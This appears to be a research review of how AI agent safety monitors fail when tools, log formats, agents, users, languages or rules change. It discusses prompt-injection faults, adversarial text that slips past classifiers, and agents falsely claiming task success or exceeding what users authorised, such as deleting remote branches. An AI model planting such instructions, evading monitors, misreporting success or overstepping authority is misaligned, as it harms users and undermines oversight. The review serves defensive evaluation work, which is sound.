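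They tried this on the quality of chatbot answers. A cheap AI judge scored answers to 4,961 prompts, and a stronger model, GPT-5, supplied the labels. They fitted the correction on one chatbot's answers and applied it to four other sets of answers. The correction passed the test for a rerun of the same chatbot, a larger model and a chatbot with different instructions. It failed for a chatbot told to give bad, confusing answers, where the mean residual was −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Every chatbot got the same prompts, so a company that checked only whether its users' requests had changed would have missed the problem.

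Adding −0.31 to the average would fix it but not the individual scores, so Landesberg and Narayan recommend fitting a new correction. They also suggest checking each tenth of the scores separately to catch errors that cancel out.

The recommended sample of 50 to 200 labels is far too small for rare unsafe actions. If the true rate tripled from 0.1% to 0.3%, a random sample of 200 traces would still have a 55% chance of containing no unsafe ones. A sample of 5,000 would contain about 15 unsafe traces on average, compared with five at the old rate, which is a large enough difference to notice.

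Another approach uses only the classifier's scores, without labels. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a detector that compares a classifier's most recent 100 or 200 scores with its earlier ones. It raises an alarm when the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions exceeds a limit. Leong tested it with four safety classifiers under five kinds of change, such as paraphrased harmful prompts and real jailbreaks.

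The detector succeeded in 694 of 800 runs (86.8%). A run counted as a success if the detector raised an alarm after the change and raised none in a matching run without the change. With the shorter window, it took about 40 texts on average to detect the change. False alarm rates in the runs without a change ranged from 2% to 9.5%, depending on the classifier.

This was an easy test, as Leong acknowledges. Each stream went from entirely harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, so any reasonable classifier's scores would rise. The result doesn't show that the detector can identify a drop in a classifier's accuracy. In a simulation with smaller changes, at least 20% of the texts had to come from the new source for the detector to catch the change 80% of the time. The detector would almost certainly miss a tenfold rise in attacks on an agent, from 0.1% of traces to 1%.

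The shift detector also fails when an attack fools the classifier, because the scores then look normal. Leong tested 22 harmful prompts with added text that had made one classifier rate them safe. The detector on that classifier missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. Adding ordinary chat, code and creative writing to the stream raised the false alarm rate from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the detector's limit on a representative mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%, so the detector needs local calibration too.

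Leong also tested an automatic repair called conformal adaptation. Conformal methods return a set of possible labels that should contain the right one a chosen share of the time, here 90%. The classifier abstains if the set contains both "safe" and "unsafe", or neither. After an alarm, Leong tried to avoid needing new labels by giving more weight to old labelled cases that resembled the new ones. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) uses related methods to set thresholds with a guaranteed limit on errors, but it assumes labelled data from the same distribution as live use.

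The weights came from a membership model. For three of the four classifiers, this model separated old texts from new ones perfectly, so every old case got the same minimum weight and the adjustment had almost no effect. On paraphrased harmful prompts, the share of sets containing the right label fell from 89% to 17.5% for Llama Guard, and the adjustment raised it by only 1.5 points. For the fourth classifier, the share fell from 91% to 39.5%, and the adjustment raised it to 78.5%.

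Leong then gave the membership model only 32 numbers per text, which made perfect separation harder. On real jailbreak prompts, this raised the share from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong didn't measure the effect on the other changes. The old labelled cases were all harmless and the new ones were all harmful. A company whose old data has no examples of the new kind of case needs new labels.

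A sudden change in scores can also come from a broken monitor. Some AI models reason at length before they answer, so a tight output limit can cut them off before they give a score. With a limit of 16 tokens, three such models returned no valid score on any of 100 prompts. Software that fills in a default score would hide this problem, so Leong recommends treating empty replies as failures.

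## Moving to new tools, trace formats and agents

Recalibrating a monitor for a new setting can correct its scores, but it can't restore evidence missing from the new traces. Four technical changes affect what evidence the traces contain, and companies often make several at once.

| Change | In the calendar example | What the monitor may lose | What it may gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tools | The assistant can now make payments | Familiarity with what each call does and whether anyone can undo it | Clearer tool descriptions |
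| New trace format | The log uses JSON, a structured format for data, instead of sentences | Wording it learned to recognise | The exact arguments of each call |
| New harness | Some calls need approval, and sessions last for days | Anything the new harness doesn't log, such as the agent's reasoning | Approvals, permissions and session history |
| New agent | A different model makes the decisions | Habits that used to precede unsafe actions | Fuller reasoning, if the new model writes it out |

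Studies also tend to make several of these changes at once. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a way to compress long traces for safety checks, notes that tool-safety datasets often rely on particular tool definitions, simulators and permission systems, and that their criteria for safety differ. When a monitor does worse on a second dataset, it is often impossible to tell which change caused the drop.

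Changing one thing at a time gives clearer results. To test format alone, a researcher could write the same 500 traces in two layouts and run the monitor on both. Suppose the monitor judges 30 traces correctly only in the old layout and 10 correctly only in the new one. Accuracy drops by 4 points. If format made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen about twice in 1,000 tests. With different traces for each layout, a 4-point drop could easily be chance.

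### Traces full of structured data

In *TraceSafe*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 monitors on traces that are mostly JSON. They took runs in which five models had completed tool-use tasks without error, inserted one fault into each trace, and cut the trace off at that point, so the monitor had to judge a step that had not yet run. There are 12 kinds of fault, with 90 traces of each.

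| Domain | Faults |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Malicious instruction in a tool's description; malicious instruction in a tool's output |
| Privacy leakage | The agent gives a tool personal details, an access key or internal data that the tool doesn't need |
| Hallucination | Argument with unclear units or format; tool that doesn't exist; invented value; extra argument nobody requested; missing data type |
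| Interface inconsistency | Outdated version of a tool; description that contradicts the tool's name |

Thirteen of the monitors are general-purpose models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and several Qwen models. The seven specialised guards are Llama Guard 3, three sizes of Qwen3Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian, and services from Amazon and Google. The table shows how some of the monitors performed when asked only whether a trace was safe. Most of the published averages for unsafe traces seem to include the benign traces, so the second column averages only the 12 faults.

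| Monitor | Unsafe traces flagged | Benign traces flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 92% | 83% |
| Google's guard | 91% | 80% |
| Qwen3-14B | 88% | 86% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 53% | 35% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 14% | 2% |
| Granite Guardian | 7% | 1% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 4% | 1% |

None of these monitors separated the two groups well. Most general-purpose models flagged nearly everything, and most specialised guards flagged almost nothing. Llama Guard 3 caught every leak of personal details, which are visible in the text, but only about 3% of the planted instructions.

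The definition of "unsafe" explains part of the guards' poor results. It includes faults such as a missing data type, which is a documentation error that many companies wouldn't want a safety alert for. When Chen and colleagues gave Granite Guardian their list of faults, it flagged 30% of the unsafe traces instead of 7%, and 14% of the benign ones instead of 1%. It caught 53% of injections and leaks, up from 16%.

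They also asked the general-purpose models to label each trace as "benign" or as one of the four domains. Qwen3-14B chose the right domain for 83% of the unsafe traces and recognised 84% of the benign ones. This was a large improvement, and the other Qwen3 models also improved a lot, but GPT-5 mini chose the right domain for only 10% of the unsafe traces. Asking for a category is worth trying, but it doesn't help every model.

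Chen and colleagues compared the models' F1 scores on these traces with their results on other tests to find out which skills matter. The F1 scores had a correlation of 0.80 with a test of spotting false claims in text based on structured data, 0.63 with a coding test, and only 0.05 with resistance to jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models are limited mainly by their ability to read structured data, rather than by their safety training.

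This is plausible, because a monitor can't judge a tool call it has misread. But the correlations are weaker evidence than they look. With 13 models, the plausible range would be about 0.45 to 0.94 for the first correlation and −0.52 to 0.58 for the last, so the ranges overlap. F1 is also a poor measure because the collection has 1,080 unsafe traces and only about 90 benign ones, so flagging every trace would give an F1 of 0.96.

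Resistance to jailbreaks measures whether a model itself refuses harmful requests, which is different from how well it judges traces. Training a model specifically to judge traces can help considerably. StepGuard scored 14 points higher on ATBench than the model it started from.

The monitors' average accuracy was roughly flat for traces up to about 22,000 characters and rose for longer ones. It was also higher for traces with at least 15 steps than for those with five. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because tool definitions take up most of a short trace, while a larger share of a long one describes what the agent did.

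This result may not apply to finished traces. Each faulty trace in *TraceSafe* stops at the faulty step, so the monitor can always look for the fault at the end. In ATBench, a risk can appear early and cause harm several turns later, and GPT-5.4 was much less accurate there than on the shorter traces of R-Judge. The two collections differ in other ways, but the distance between the risk and the harm may well matter more than trace length.

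### From OpenClaw to Codex

A new harness can change which dangers exist as well as what the log contains. The Shanghai group that built ATBench adapted it for two harnesses in *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex*. OpenClaw runs agents that use messaging accounts, files and add-on skills over long sessions. Codex is OpenAI's system for coding agents, which edit code repositories and run commands.

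ATBench classifies each unsafe trace by where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm followed. Both new versions keep this three-part classification but change the categories. The OpenClaw version mainly adds categories, such as confusion about who sent a message, corrupted session memory and bypassed approvals. It also adds a harm category for legal and audit problems.

For Codex, they added only a few categories, including instructions hidden in repository files, compromised software packages and destructive changes to the workspace. More often, they gave an existing category a more specific meaning. Misleading tool feedback, for example, now includes a false test result. They then used the new lists in the same pipeline that had generated the original ATBench traces.

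Each version has 500 traces. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), which describes the group's newer guard, reports 296 unsafe and 204 safe traces for ATBench-Claw, and 250 of each for ATBench-Codex. Combined with the published accuracy and recall, these counts determine the share of safe traces that each monitor flagged. Each cell below shows the OpenClaw figure, then the Codex figure.

| Monitor | Accuracy | Unsafe traces caught | Safe traces flagged |
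|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG | 87% / 82% | 93% / 92% | 21% / 28% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 84% / 77% | 88% / 79% | 22% / 26% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% / 68% | 76% / 39% | 13% / 3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 74% / 65% | 60% / 34% | 5% / 5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 64% / 55% | 40% / 10% | 2% / 0% |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 51% / 51% | 18% / 2% | 1% / 0% |

Eight of the 11 models tested were less accurate on ATBench-Codex, and ten caught a smaller share of the unsafe traces. The specialised guards generally declined the most. Qwen3Guard-4B did worse than its accuracy suggests, because it called nearly every trace safe and ATBench-Codex has a larger share of safe traces.

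The researchers also compared AgentDoG, Qwen3.5-397B and Llama 3.3 70B on each kind of risk. On Codex, AgentDoG led in almost every category, and the gaps between the three were widest for risks such as compromised packages, repository files, shell scripts and unverified claims of success. These risks may help explain why guards built for chat did so badly, since a shell command can delete a project without containing any words that would look harmful in a conversation.

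The models' order was much more stable than their scores. The Spearman correlation between the 11 models' accuracy rankings on the two versions is 0.93. A company could reasonably use the OpenClaw results to shortlist monitors for Codex, but not to predict how many unsafe traces they would catch there.

These tests don't isolate the effect of the harness, because the tools, log format, kinds of danger and share of unsafe traces also changed. The traces are synthetic, so they may leave out details that would appear in a real Codex session, or include cues that wouldn't.

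AgentDoG's first place calls for more caution than the other results. The same laboratory produced AgentDoG and both test sets, and AgentDoG's training data came from a pipeline very similar to theirs. The researchers also prompted the general-purpose models with AgentDoG's instructions. The result is therefore partly internal validation, which may be why AgentDoG does so much better here than on the NVIDIA traces that Zheng and colleagues used.

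### When a monitor trains on the new format first

*AgentDoG 1.5* reports good results on both harnesses for guards with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. The 4-billion-parameter guard judged 84.0% of the OpenClaw traces and 80.0% of the Codex traces correctly. The smallest guard scored 78.4% and 70.2%, higher than every larger specialised guard in the comparison.

However, the researchers first trained the guards on traces in the style of each harness. They describe the results as robust generalisation, but they measured performance after adaptation. In medicine, this is called model updating, and the updated guards still need external validation. The earlier paper reported scores of 87.2% and 82.2% for the older AgentDoG and mentions no such adaptation, so these figures don't show that the extra training helped.

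There is stronger evidence that monitors can be adapted with little training data. The researchers needed only about 1,000 examples, chosen from a larger pool. They worked out how the model's weights should change to favour correct verdicts on a small set of target prompts, then kept the examples that would move the weights most nearly in that direction. A company could try the same method with target prompts from its own traces, though it would need a separate set of labelled traces to test the result.

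Format can also stop a monitor from giving a usable answer. The two smallest untrained Qwen3.5 models have no results in this comparison because too few of their replies followed the required output format. A company that changes its log layout should check how often the monitor returns a valid verdict before comparing accuracy.

### Making the tool's name useless as a clue

If most traces that mention a payment tool are unsafe, a monitor can score well in training by distrusting every payment. It will then raise false alarms in an accounts department, and it may overlook a dangerous tool that it has never seen. Zheng and colleagues designed StepGen, the system that generates StepGuard's training data, to prevent this. It produces four related traces at a time:

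1. An unsafe trace, with a marked step where the agent first does something unsafe.
2. A safe trace that is identical up to that step, where the agent refuses the risky action.
3. Another safe trace with the same beginning, where the agent notices the risk and finishes the task safely.
4. A separate harmless trace in which an agent uses the same set of tools for ordinary work.

The second and third traces help the monitor learn which action made the difference, because everything before that action is the same. The tool's name can still be a clue, since an agent that refuses a payment never calls the payment tool, so the fourth trace shows the tool in legitimate use. Rules then check the structure of each group, and an AI model checks whether the scenario is realistic and the marked step is right.

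Adding the harmless traces raised StepGuard's F1 on TS-Bench-Harm from 69.2 to 75.2, with the same number of training examples. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the monitor relies less on which tool the agent uses. This is reasonable, but F1 combines missed attacks with false alarms, and the test didn't separate familiar tools from new ones.

### Testing with tools the monitor has never seen

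A test of whether a monitor transfers to new tools should hold out whole families of tools. Otherwise the monitor could be trained on one company's email tool and tested on another's, which has a different name but does the same thing.

1. Group the tools by what they do, such as payments, email or file storage.
2. Remove every training trace that contains a tool from one family, and train the monitor on the rest.
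3. Train a second monitor after removing the same number of traces at random. This shows how much accuracy falls simply because there is less data.
4. Test both monitors on the same safe and unsafe traces from the missing family.
5. Repeat for each family, and report missed attacks, false alarms and the variation between families.

The agent, harness and log format should stay the same throughout. If one family has only unsafe traces, the test can't show whether the monitor would allow legitimate uses. As with workplaces, testing more families is more useful than testing more traces from each.

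In the closest published test, Zheng and colleagues removed traces with familiar tools from StepGuard's first training stage, and the monitor's average accuracy rose slightly. This is encouraging, but the average covers all the test traces, so it could hide a problem with one kind of tool. A simple probe also kept working when Sinha moved it to travel tools, though only 15 unsafe cases were available.

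*Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* suggests comparing common tools with unseen ones, but breaks down its results by kind of risk. *AgentDoG 1.5* drew on a pool of 5,973 tools and servers for its training traces. With a pool that large, a buyer would need to know which test tools were really new.

A buyer who can't retrain a monitor can still test it by renaming the tools. If "send_payment" becomes "tool_17" while its description stays the same, the correct verdict shouldn't change. Many changed verdicts would mean the monitor relies heavily on names. The buyer should also try a description that contradicts the name. *TraceSafe* includes this fault, and Qwen3-14B identified fewer than 5% of these cases when it had to name the exact fault from a full list.

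### A new agent changes what the signals mean

The best direct evidence on moving a monitor to a new agent comes from a monitor that predicts task failure rather than harm. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that operates a desktop computer by looking at the screen. The agent failed 71 of 361 tasks from the OSWorld benchmark and claimed success at the end of 64 of those failed tasks.

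The agent's claim of success was almost useless as a signal, because the agent made it in 90% of its failures and 92% of its successes. A weaker agent, UI-TARS, also made many false claims on the same tasks. When the first agent claimed success, it was right 81% of the time, compared with 45% for UI-TARS. Most of that difference comes from how often each agent succeeds, so a monitor that gave both agents' claims the same weight would be badly miscalibrated for at least one of them.

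CURA ignores such claims and looks for signs of struggle. These include long outputs, phrases such as "not working", steps that differ from those in successful runs, and unexpected changes on the screen. It combines them into a step score, *S*, and keeps a running total:

new total = max(0, old total + *S* − 0.5)

If the total starts at zero and the first three step scores are 2.0, 0.1 and 1.5, the total becomes 1.5, then 1.1, then 2.1. The effect of one high score soon fades, but repeated high scores push the total over the threshold and set off an alarm.

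Kumar and colleagues set the alarm threshold using only successful runs, capping false alarms at 10%. The alarm caught 42% of failures, typically 31 steps before the end, and went off in 6.6% of successful runs. At the end of a run, however, the full set of signals distinguished failed runs from successful ones only slightly better than output length alone (AUROC 0.828 versus 0.802), and the difference could be due to chance.

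Kumar and colleagues then applied the unchanged monitor to runs in which a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, did the planning. The AUROC was 0.717, and the false-alarm rate tripled. The signals still carried some information, but the old threshold no longer kept false alarms within the promised limit. They conclude that each new version of the agent needs its own threshold.

The new planner may not be the only cause. In their main experiment with it, they reran tasks that the original agent had failed. If the transfer test used those runs, its tasks were also harder, and even successful runs on hard tasks may be long and include many retries. A cleaner test would give both agents the same tasks, including easy ones.

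CURA's performance also varied widely between types of task. It caught 61% of failures on tasks that involved several applications, 22% in the browser and none in the media player or in documents. The failures it missed were usually short and looked normal. Many unsafe actions could also be short and look normal. For example, if the calendar agent immediately obeys the planted sentence and sends the attendee list, it shows no sign of difficulty.

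The method for resetting the threshold could still be useful for safety monitors, because it needs only safe runs, which are much easier to find than unsafe ones. A company needs at least 29 safe runs from the new agent, with no false alarms among them, to be 95% confident that no more than 10% of safe runs will set off an alarm. For a limit of 1%, it needs at least 299. This controls only false alarms, so the company still needs unsafe examples from the new agent to find out how many unsafe actions the monitor now misses.

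## Moving to new users, languages and rules

When a company gives its agent to a new group of users, the mix of cases may change because they may ask for different work, write in other languages or supervise the agent less closely. The new users may also have different permissions, so that an action that was safe for one person is unsafe for another. Reweighting test results by kind of case can correct for a new mix of cases, but it assumes that the correct labels stay the same.

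### One payroll file, two people

Suppose somebody asks an agent to email them the March payroll file, and the agent sends it. This is routine if the person is the finance manager, but if they're a contractor, the agent has leaked everybody's salary. The request, tool calls and reply can be identical in both cases except for the email address, which may not reveal the person's job.

If the trace doesn't show who is asking and what they are allowed to see, a monitor has no basis for scoring the two emails differently. Suppose 90 of 100 such emails go to finance managers and 10 go to contractors. The monitor will miss all 10 leaks if its threshold is above the shared score, and flag the 90 legitimate emails too if it is lower. Recalibration could set the score to 0.10, the actual leak rate, but the AUROC on these cases would still be 0.5. At a company where contractors make half of these requests,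 the calibrated score for the same text would be 0.50.

The monitor could judge every case correctly if each trace included the requester's role and the rule that only finance staff may receive payroll files. But real permissions can have exceptions and time limits. The finance manager might have allowed the contractor to receive the files for an audit, in a conversation the agent never saw, and that approval might have expired on Friday. The role also has to come from a source the requester can't edit, such as the company's login system, because a contractor can type "I'm the finance manager". *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes the general difficulty that agents choose their own route through a task while permissions may change.

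Medical researchers would identify one of two problems here. If two offices have the same payroll rule but one office's log omits the requester's role, the monitor is missing a predictor. De Winkel and colleagues could estimate missing predictors from their other data, but guessing a user's role from their writing style would be much less reliable, and a dishonest user could exploit it. If one office lets contractors see payroll data and the other doesn't, the offices define the outcome differently, as Epic and the Michigan researchers did when Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and the Michigan researchers did not.

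Recalibration can't correct for a change in what counts as a violation either. Suppose a monitor scores payroll emails to contractors at 0.8 and payments to unknown accounts at 0.7. In an office that allows the emails but not the payments, the payments should score higher. The two-number correction can't achieve this because it never changes the order of the scores.

### Tests that keep the action the same

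Most agent safety tests judge actions by their consequences. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) points out that two runs can have the same harmless result even though only one stayed within what the user authorised. The other run still damages the user's trust and control. The paper's benchmark tests agents, not monitors, but people who label traces may disagree about whether an agent exceeded its authority, because users grant that authority in ordinary language, which is more ambiguous than a list of access rights.

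Other researchers avoid some of this ambiguity by writing the permissions down. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) pairs each authorised robot mission with at least one unauthorised mission that is just as physically safe, such as a delivery to a different address. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) uses teams of three to seven agents and lists the tools each role needs and the high-risk tools it must not use, so the same call can be correct for one agent and a violation for another. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) applies this idea to guardrails, including PolicyGuard-4B and Qwen3Guard.

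Pairs make a monitor's results easy to interpret. A monitor that ignores permissions gives the same verdict on both cases in every pair, so it gets half of the cases right but never both cases in a pair. Random guessing would get both right in a quarter of the pairs.

For simple rules, a company may not need a monitor. If the agent can open only the files the requester may open, it can't send the payroll file to a contractor who isn't allowed to see it. Zhou and Zhang recommend that evaluations examine the unauthorised effects that remain possible as well as what agents actually did. If no contractor has asked for the payroll file yet, a log of past runs will look safe even if the agent would have sent it.

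### Monitors that read the rules

A monitor can read the company's rules each time it judges a case, instead of learning one fixed definition of "unsafe". In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2026) trained guards to do this with rules that users write. But in Pham and colleagues' tests, DynaGuard did no better on PolicyGuardBench than flagging every case would, so a monitor that accepts any rule may still apply unfamiliar ones incorrectly.

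This may be because guards memorise the policies they were trained on. That would fit another result from Pham and colleagues, in which training their guard on PolicyGuardBench's policies improved its performance on that benchmark but hardly improved it on another test of written policies.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) describes a way to make memorising harder for guards that judge images. Each of its 1,908 training groups shows one image with a policy that should block it and a policy that should allow it. A guard that ignores the policy can't get both right. The training data also includes reworded versions of the policies, so the guard can't rely on familiar wording. A developer could do the same with traces by pairing the payroll email with a rule that permits it and a rule that forbids it. StepGuard's training groups vary the agent's actions, which doesn't directly teach a monitor to respond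 to a change in the rules.

In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) built a dataset covering ten families of agent policies about tools, resources and the conditions for using them. They ran the tool calls and used the recorded results to help decide whether each call broke the policy. They used 698 scenarios to generate training data and another 254 for tests that people reviewed. An AI attacker kept generating new requests, and they retrained the guard on a balanced set of the results.

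The trained guard reduced successful attacks by 40% to 44% compared with putting the policy in the agent's instructions, and it rejected fewer harmless requests. This is a good result for a company that can build a test environment for its own tools. But the test held out scenarios rather than whole families of policies, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the guard would enforce a kind of rule that was not in its training.

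### Adapting a fixed classifier to a company's rules

A company that can't retrain its guard may still be able to correct the guard's verdicts. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, leave the guard unchanged and add a small layer that learns where its verdicts conflict with the company's rules:

1. The guard labels a prompt and response "safe" or "unsafe".
2. A probe reads the guard's internal values and estimates how likely that verdict is to be wrong under the company's rules. "Safe" and "unsafe" verdicts have separate probes, because a wrong "safe" is always a missed violation and a wrong "unsafe" is always a false alarm.
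3. Platt scaling calibrates each probe's estimates.
4. If the verdict is more likely to be wrong than right, the layer reverses it.

Sandoval and Topcu tested this with three guards on two English datasets of single exchanges, PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix. An AI judge, GPT-5 Nano, labeled the texts using the written rules. In the table, "missed texts caught" is the share of unsafe texts that the guard had passed and the new layer then blocked. The last column shows results for a version of the layer that saw only the guard's confidence score.

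| Guard and dataset | Agreement with the rules | Safe texts blocked | Missed texts caught | Caught with score only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, PKU | 86% → 93% | 5% → 8% | 70% | 22% |
| WildGuard, PKU | 91% → 93% | 12% → 7% | 38% | 6% |
| Beaver, PKU | 79% → 92% | 2% → 9% | 81% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 3, WildGuardMix | 92% → 94% | 4% → 3% | 35% | 10% |
| WildGuard, WildGuardMix | 93% → 95% | 4% → 3% | 29% | 3% |
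| Beaver, WildGuardMix | 90% → 93% | 1% → 3% | 55% | 45% |

Agreement improved in all six cases. The score-only version mostly just moves the threshold, and for Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard it caught far fewer of the missed texts. The guards' internal values evidently contained information about the rules that was missing from their scores. A company that buys a guard through an online service usually can't see those values.

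The layer also needed many labels. Sandoval and Topcu trained and calibrated it on 80% of each dataset, about 13,100 items in one and 9,400 in the other. An AI judge can supply these labels cheaply, but the layer then learns the judge's mistakes. When they checked the verdicts against human labels instead, agreement rose in four cases and fell in two. The largest fall, from 98.7% to 95.7%, was for WildGuard on WildGuardMix. WildGuard had trained on much of that dataset, so its starting figure was probably inflated.

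Sandoval and Topcu tested only one added rule directly. Under this rule, a response is unsafe if it agrees to help with a harmful request, even if it contains nothing harmful. Llama Guard 3 and Beaver had not trained on this rule, and on PKU-SafeRLHF the share of violations they caught was about 12 percentage points lower for it than for familiar rules. The layer reduced the gap to at most 1.8 points. However, Sandoval and Topcu attribute most of this gain to the layer catching more missed texts in general, so it is weak evidence that the layer can learn a new rule.

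The researchers also used the layer to detect changes in traffic. With Llama Guard 3 as the guard, they gradually mixed in texts from a category of harm that the layer hadn't trained on. The layer raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new category reached 11.5% of traffic. It also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 runs without a change. In 79 of 100 similar episodes, retraining the layer kept performance within five percentage points of its earlier level, but the share of unsafe texts caught rose in only 44 of those 79. The typical episode required 600 labels, half of them just to test the update.

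The method can't solve the payroll problem unless the text shows who has permission. If the guard receives identical text for the manager and the contractor, its internal values are identical too, so the layer makes the same correction to both.

### Translated attacks in 133 languages

Changing the language should not change the correct label, but a monitor may understand the new text less well. Ant Group's SingGuard Team (2026), in *SingGuard-NSFA*, built guards that check a user's request or an agent's response for threats such as planted instructions, data theft and misuse of tools. The guards read one message at a time, so the results apply only indirectly to monitors that read whole traces.

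The team's main tests contain 63,431 requests and 29,972 responses in 133 languages. AI models wrote the English samples, and a translation model translated each one into Chinese and one of 131 other languages. The pipeline then dropped samples whose safety label changed after translation. This filter removes bad translations, but probably also texts that are hard for AI models to judge in that language.

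The team built another test from 562 English samples in five existing datasets: AgentHarm, ATBench, InjecAgent, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. After translation it had 3,435 samples, 67% of them unsafe. There are about six versions of each original, so the samples provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests. The table shows results on the main request test, then on this one. The shares of safe samples flagged are calculated from the published precision and recall.

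| Guard | Unsafe samples caught | Safe samples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SingGuard-NSFA, 9 billion parameters | 99% / 98% | 4% / 33% |
| AgentDoG 1.5 | 90% / 100% | 20% / 73% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 53% / 87% | 2% / 51% |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 | 61% / 68% | 1% / 38% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 48% / 63% | 1% / 40% |

SingGuard-NSFA had the highest F1 on both tests, 97.0 and 91.3. But its false-positive rate was about eight times as high on samples from other datasets. The 91.3 is also less impressive than it looks, because flagging every sample in that test would score 80.5.

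A mismatch between the definition of "unsafe" and the borrowed samples probably explains more of the extra false alarms than language does, since both tests cover the same languages. The team chose all 562 originals because they appeared risky, so many of those its AI labellers later called safe are probably borderline. The team also told the labellers to mark a text as having no risk if the danger, such as violence, falls outside its categories. Flagging such a text therefore counts as an error here, though it might be correct under another company's rules.

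The published results combine all the languages. If the filters removed about the same share of samples from each language, English and Chinese make up two thirds of the main tests, and the 120 least-resourced languages together make up a sixth. A guard that was right 85% of the time in those 120 languages and 98% of the time in the rest would still have an overall accuracy of about 96%. The team acknowledges that performance may be worse in low-resource languages, because the models that wrote and labelled the samples learned mostly from English and Chinese.

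Translated samples also can't show how people in other countries use agents. A request from an office in Thailand might mix Thai and English, name local payment services or use workplace abbreviations that a translated English request wouldn't contain. A company with Thai users should test its monitor on requests those users wrote.

### New and experienced users

Users with the same language and permissions may still use an agent differently. Anthropic studied this in Claude Code, its coding agent. New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Among people who had used it at least 750 times, the figure was more than 40%, according to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy anthropic*. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, about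 9% of the time compared with 5% for new users.

Part of the rise in automatic approval may come from users changing the settings to suit themselves, because the default at the time was to approve every action by hand (Anthropic, reprinted in The Greek Courier, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026). The default has since changed to a mode in which a classifier checks each action (Vorwerck, *Running auto mode in production*, 2026), so the percentages may be out of date.

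These habits could affect a monitor because a human approval is evidence that the user authorised an action. A monitor trained on traces in which people approved each step might treat missing approvals as a warning sign and raise more false alarms for experienced users. Automatic approval also gives people fewer chances to stop an unsafe action, so more of the completed actions may be unsafe.

Users also differ in how much work they hand over at once. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI model rated how much each user seemed to know about the task. A typical prompt from a novice led to about five actions, compared with 12 for an expert. If a monitor flags 1% of safe actions for both groups and its errors are independent, it will interrupt about 5% of the novice's prompts and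 11% of the expert's.

During those seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent on writing and data analysis rose from about 10% to 20%. If a company had tested its monitor on a representative sample of this work in October, that sample would no longer have been representative by April.

None of these studies reports a monitor's accuracy for different groups of users, and no such figures for agent monitors appear to have been published. We therefore don't know whether monitors work equally well for novices and experts, or for employees in different jobs.

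If unsafe actions are rare, a company can compare the monitor's false-positive rates across groups without labelling any traces, because the share of a group's traces that the monitor flags is close to its false-positive rate for that group. With 1,000 traces from each of two groups, flag rates of 1% and 3% would have 95% intervals of about 0.5% to 1.8% and 2.0% to 4.3%, so the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. Finding out whether the monitor misses more unsafe actions in one group is much harder, because the company would need enough labelled unsafe traces from both.

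## From labelled traces to live use

Anthropic has published error rates for the classifier behind auto mode in Claude Code, its coding agent. This classifier monitors real work and replaces the prompts that ask users to approve each action. Other researchers have also tested it, and its measured miss rate ranges from 6% to 81%, depending on the test.

### What the auto mode classifier checks

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three routes that an action can take.

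1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run without a check. So do actions that match a user's own narrow permission rules.
2. Edits to files in the project folder also run without a check, because users can review them through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.

The classifier is a Claude model that works in two stages. It first gives a quick verdict, under instructions to lean towards blocking. If that verdict is to block, it reasons at length before making a final decision. The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through.

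| Test cases | Number | Error rate after stage one | Error rate after both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | 8.5% false alarms | 0.4% false alarms |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. For example, an agent deleted remote code branches after a vague request to clean up old ones. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so its 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The 5.7% figure is more precise, but it covers only data leaks.

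The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' outputs. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving something, and the outputs because attackers can plant instructions in them. The classifier also did worse on the overeager actions when it was given both. Without the outputs, it can't check facts that appear only there, such as who owns the job that the agent is about to cancel. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it.

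### A stress test with ambiguous requests

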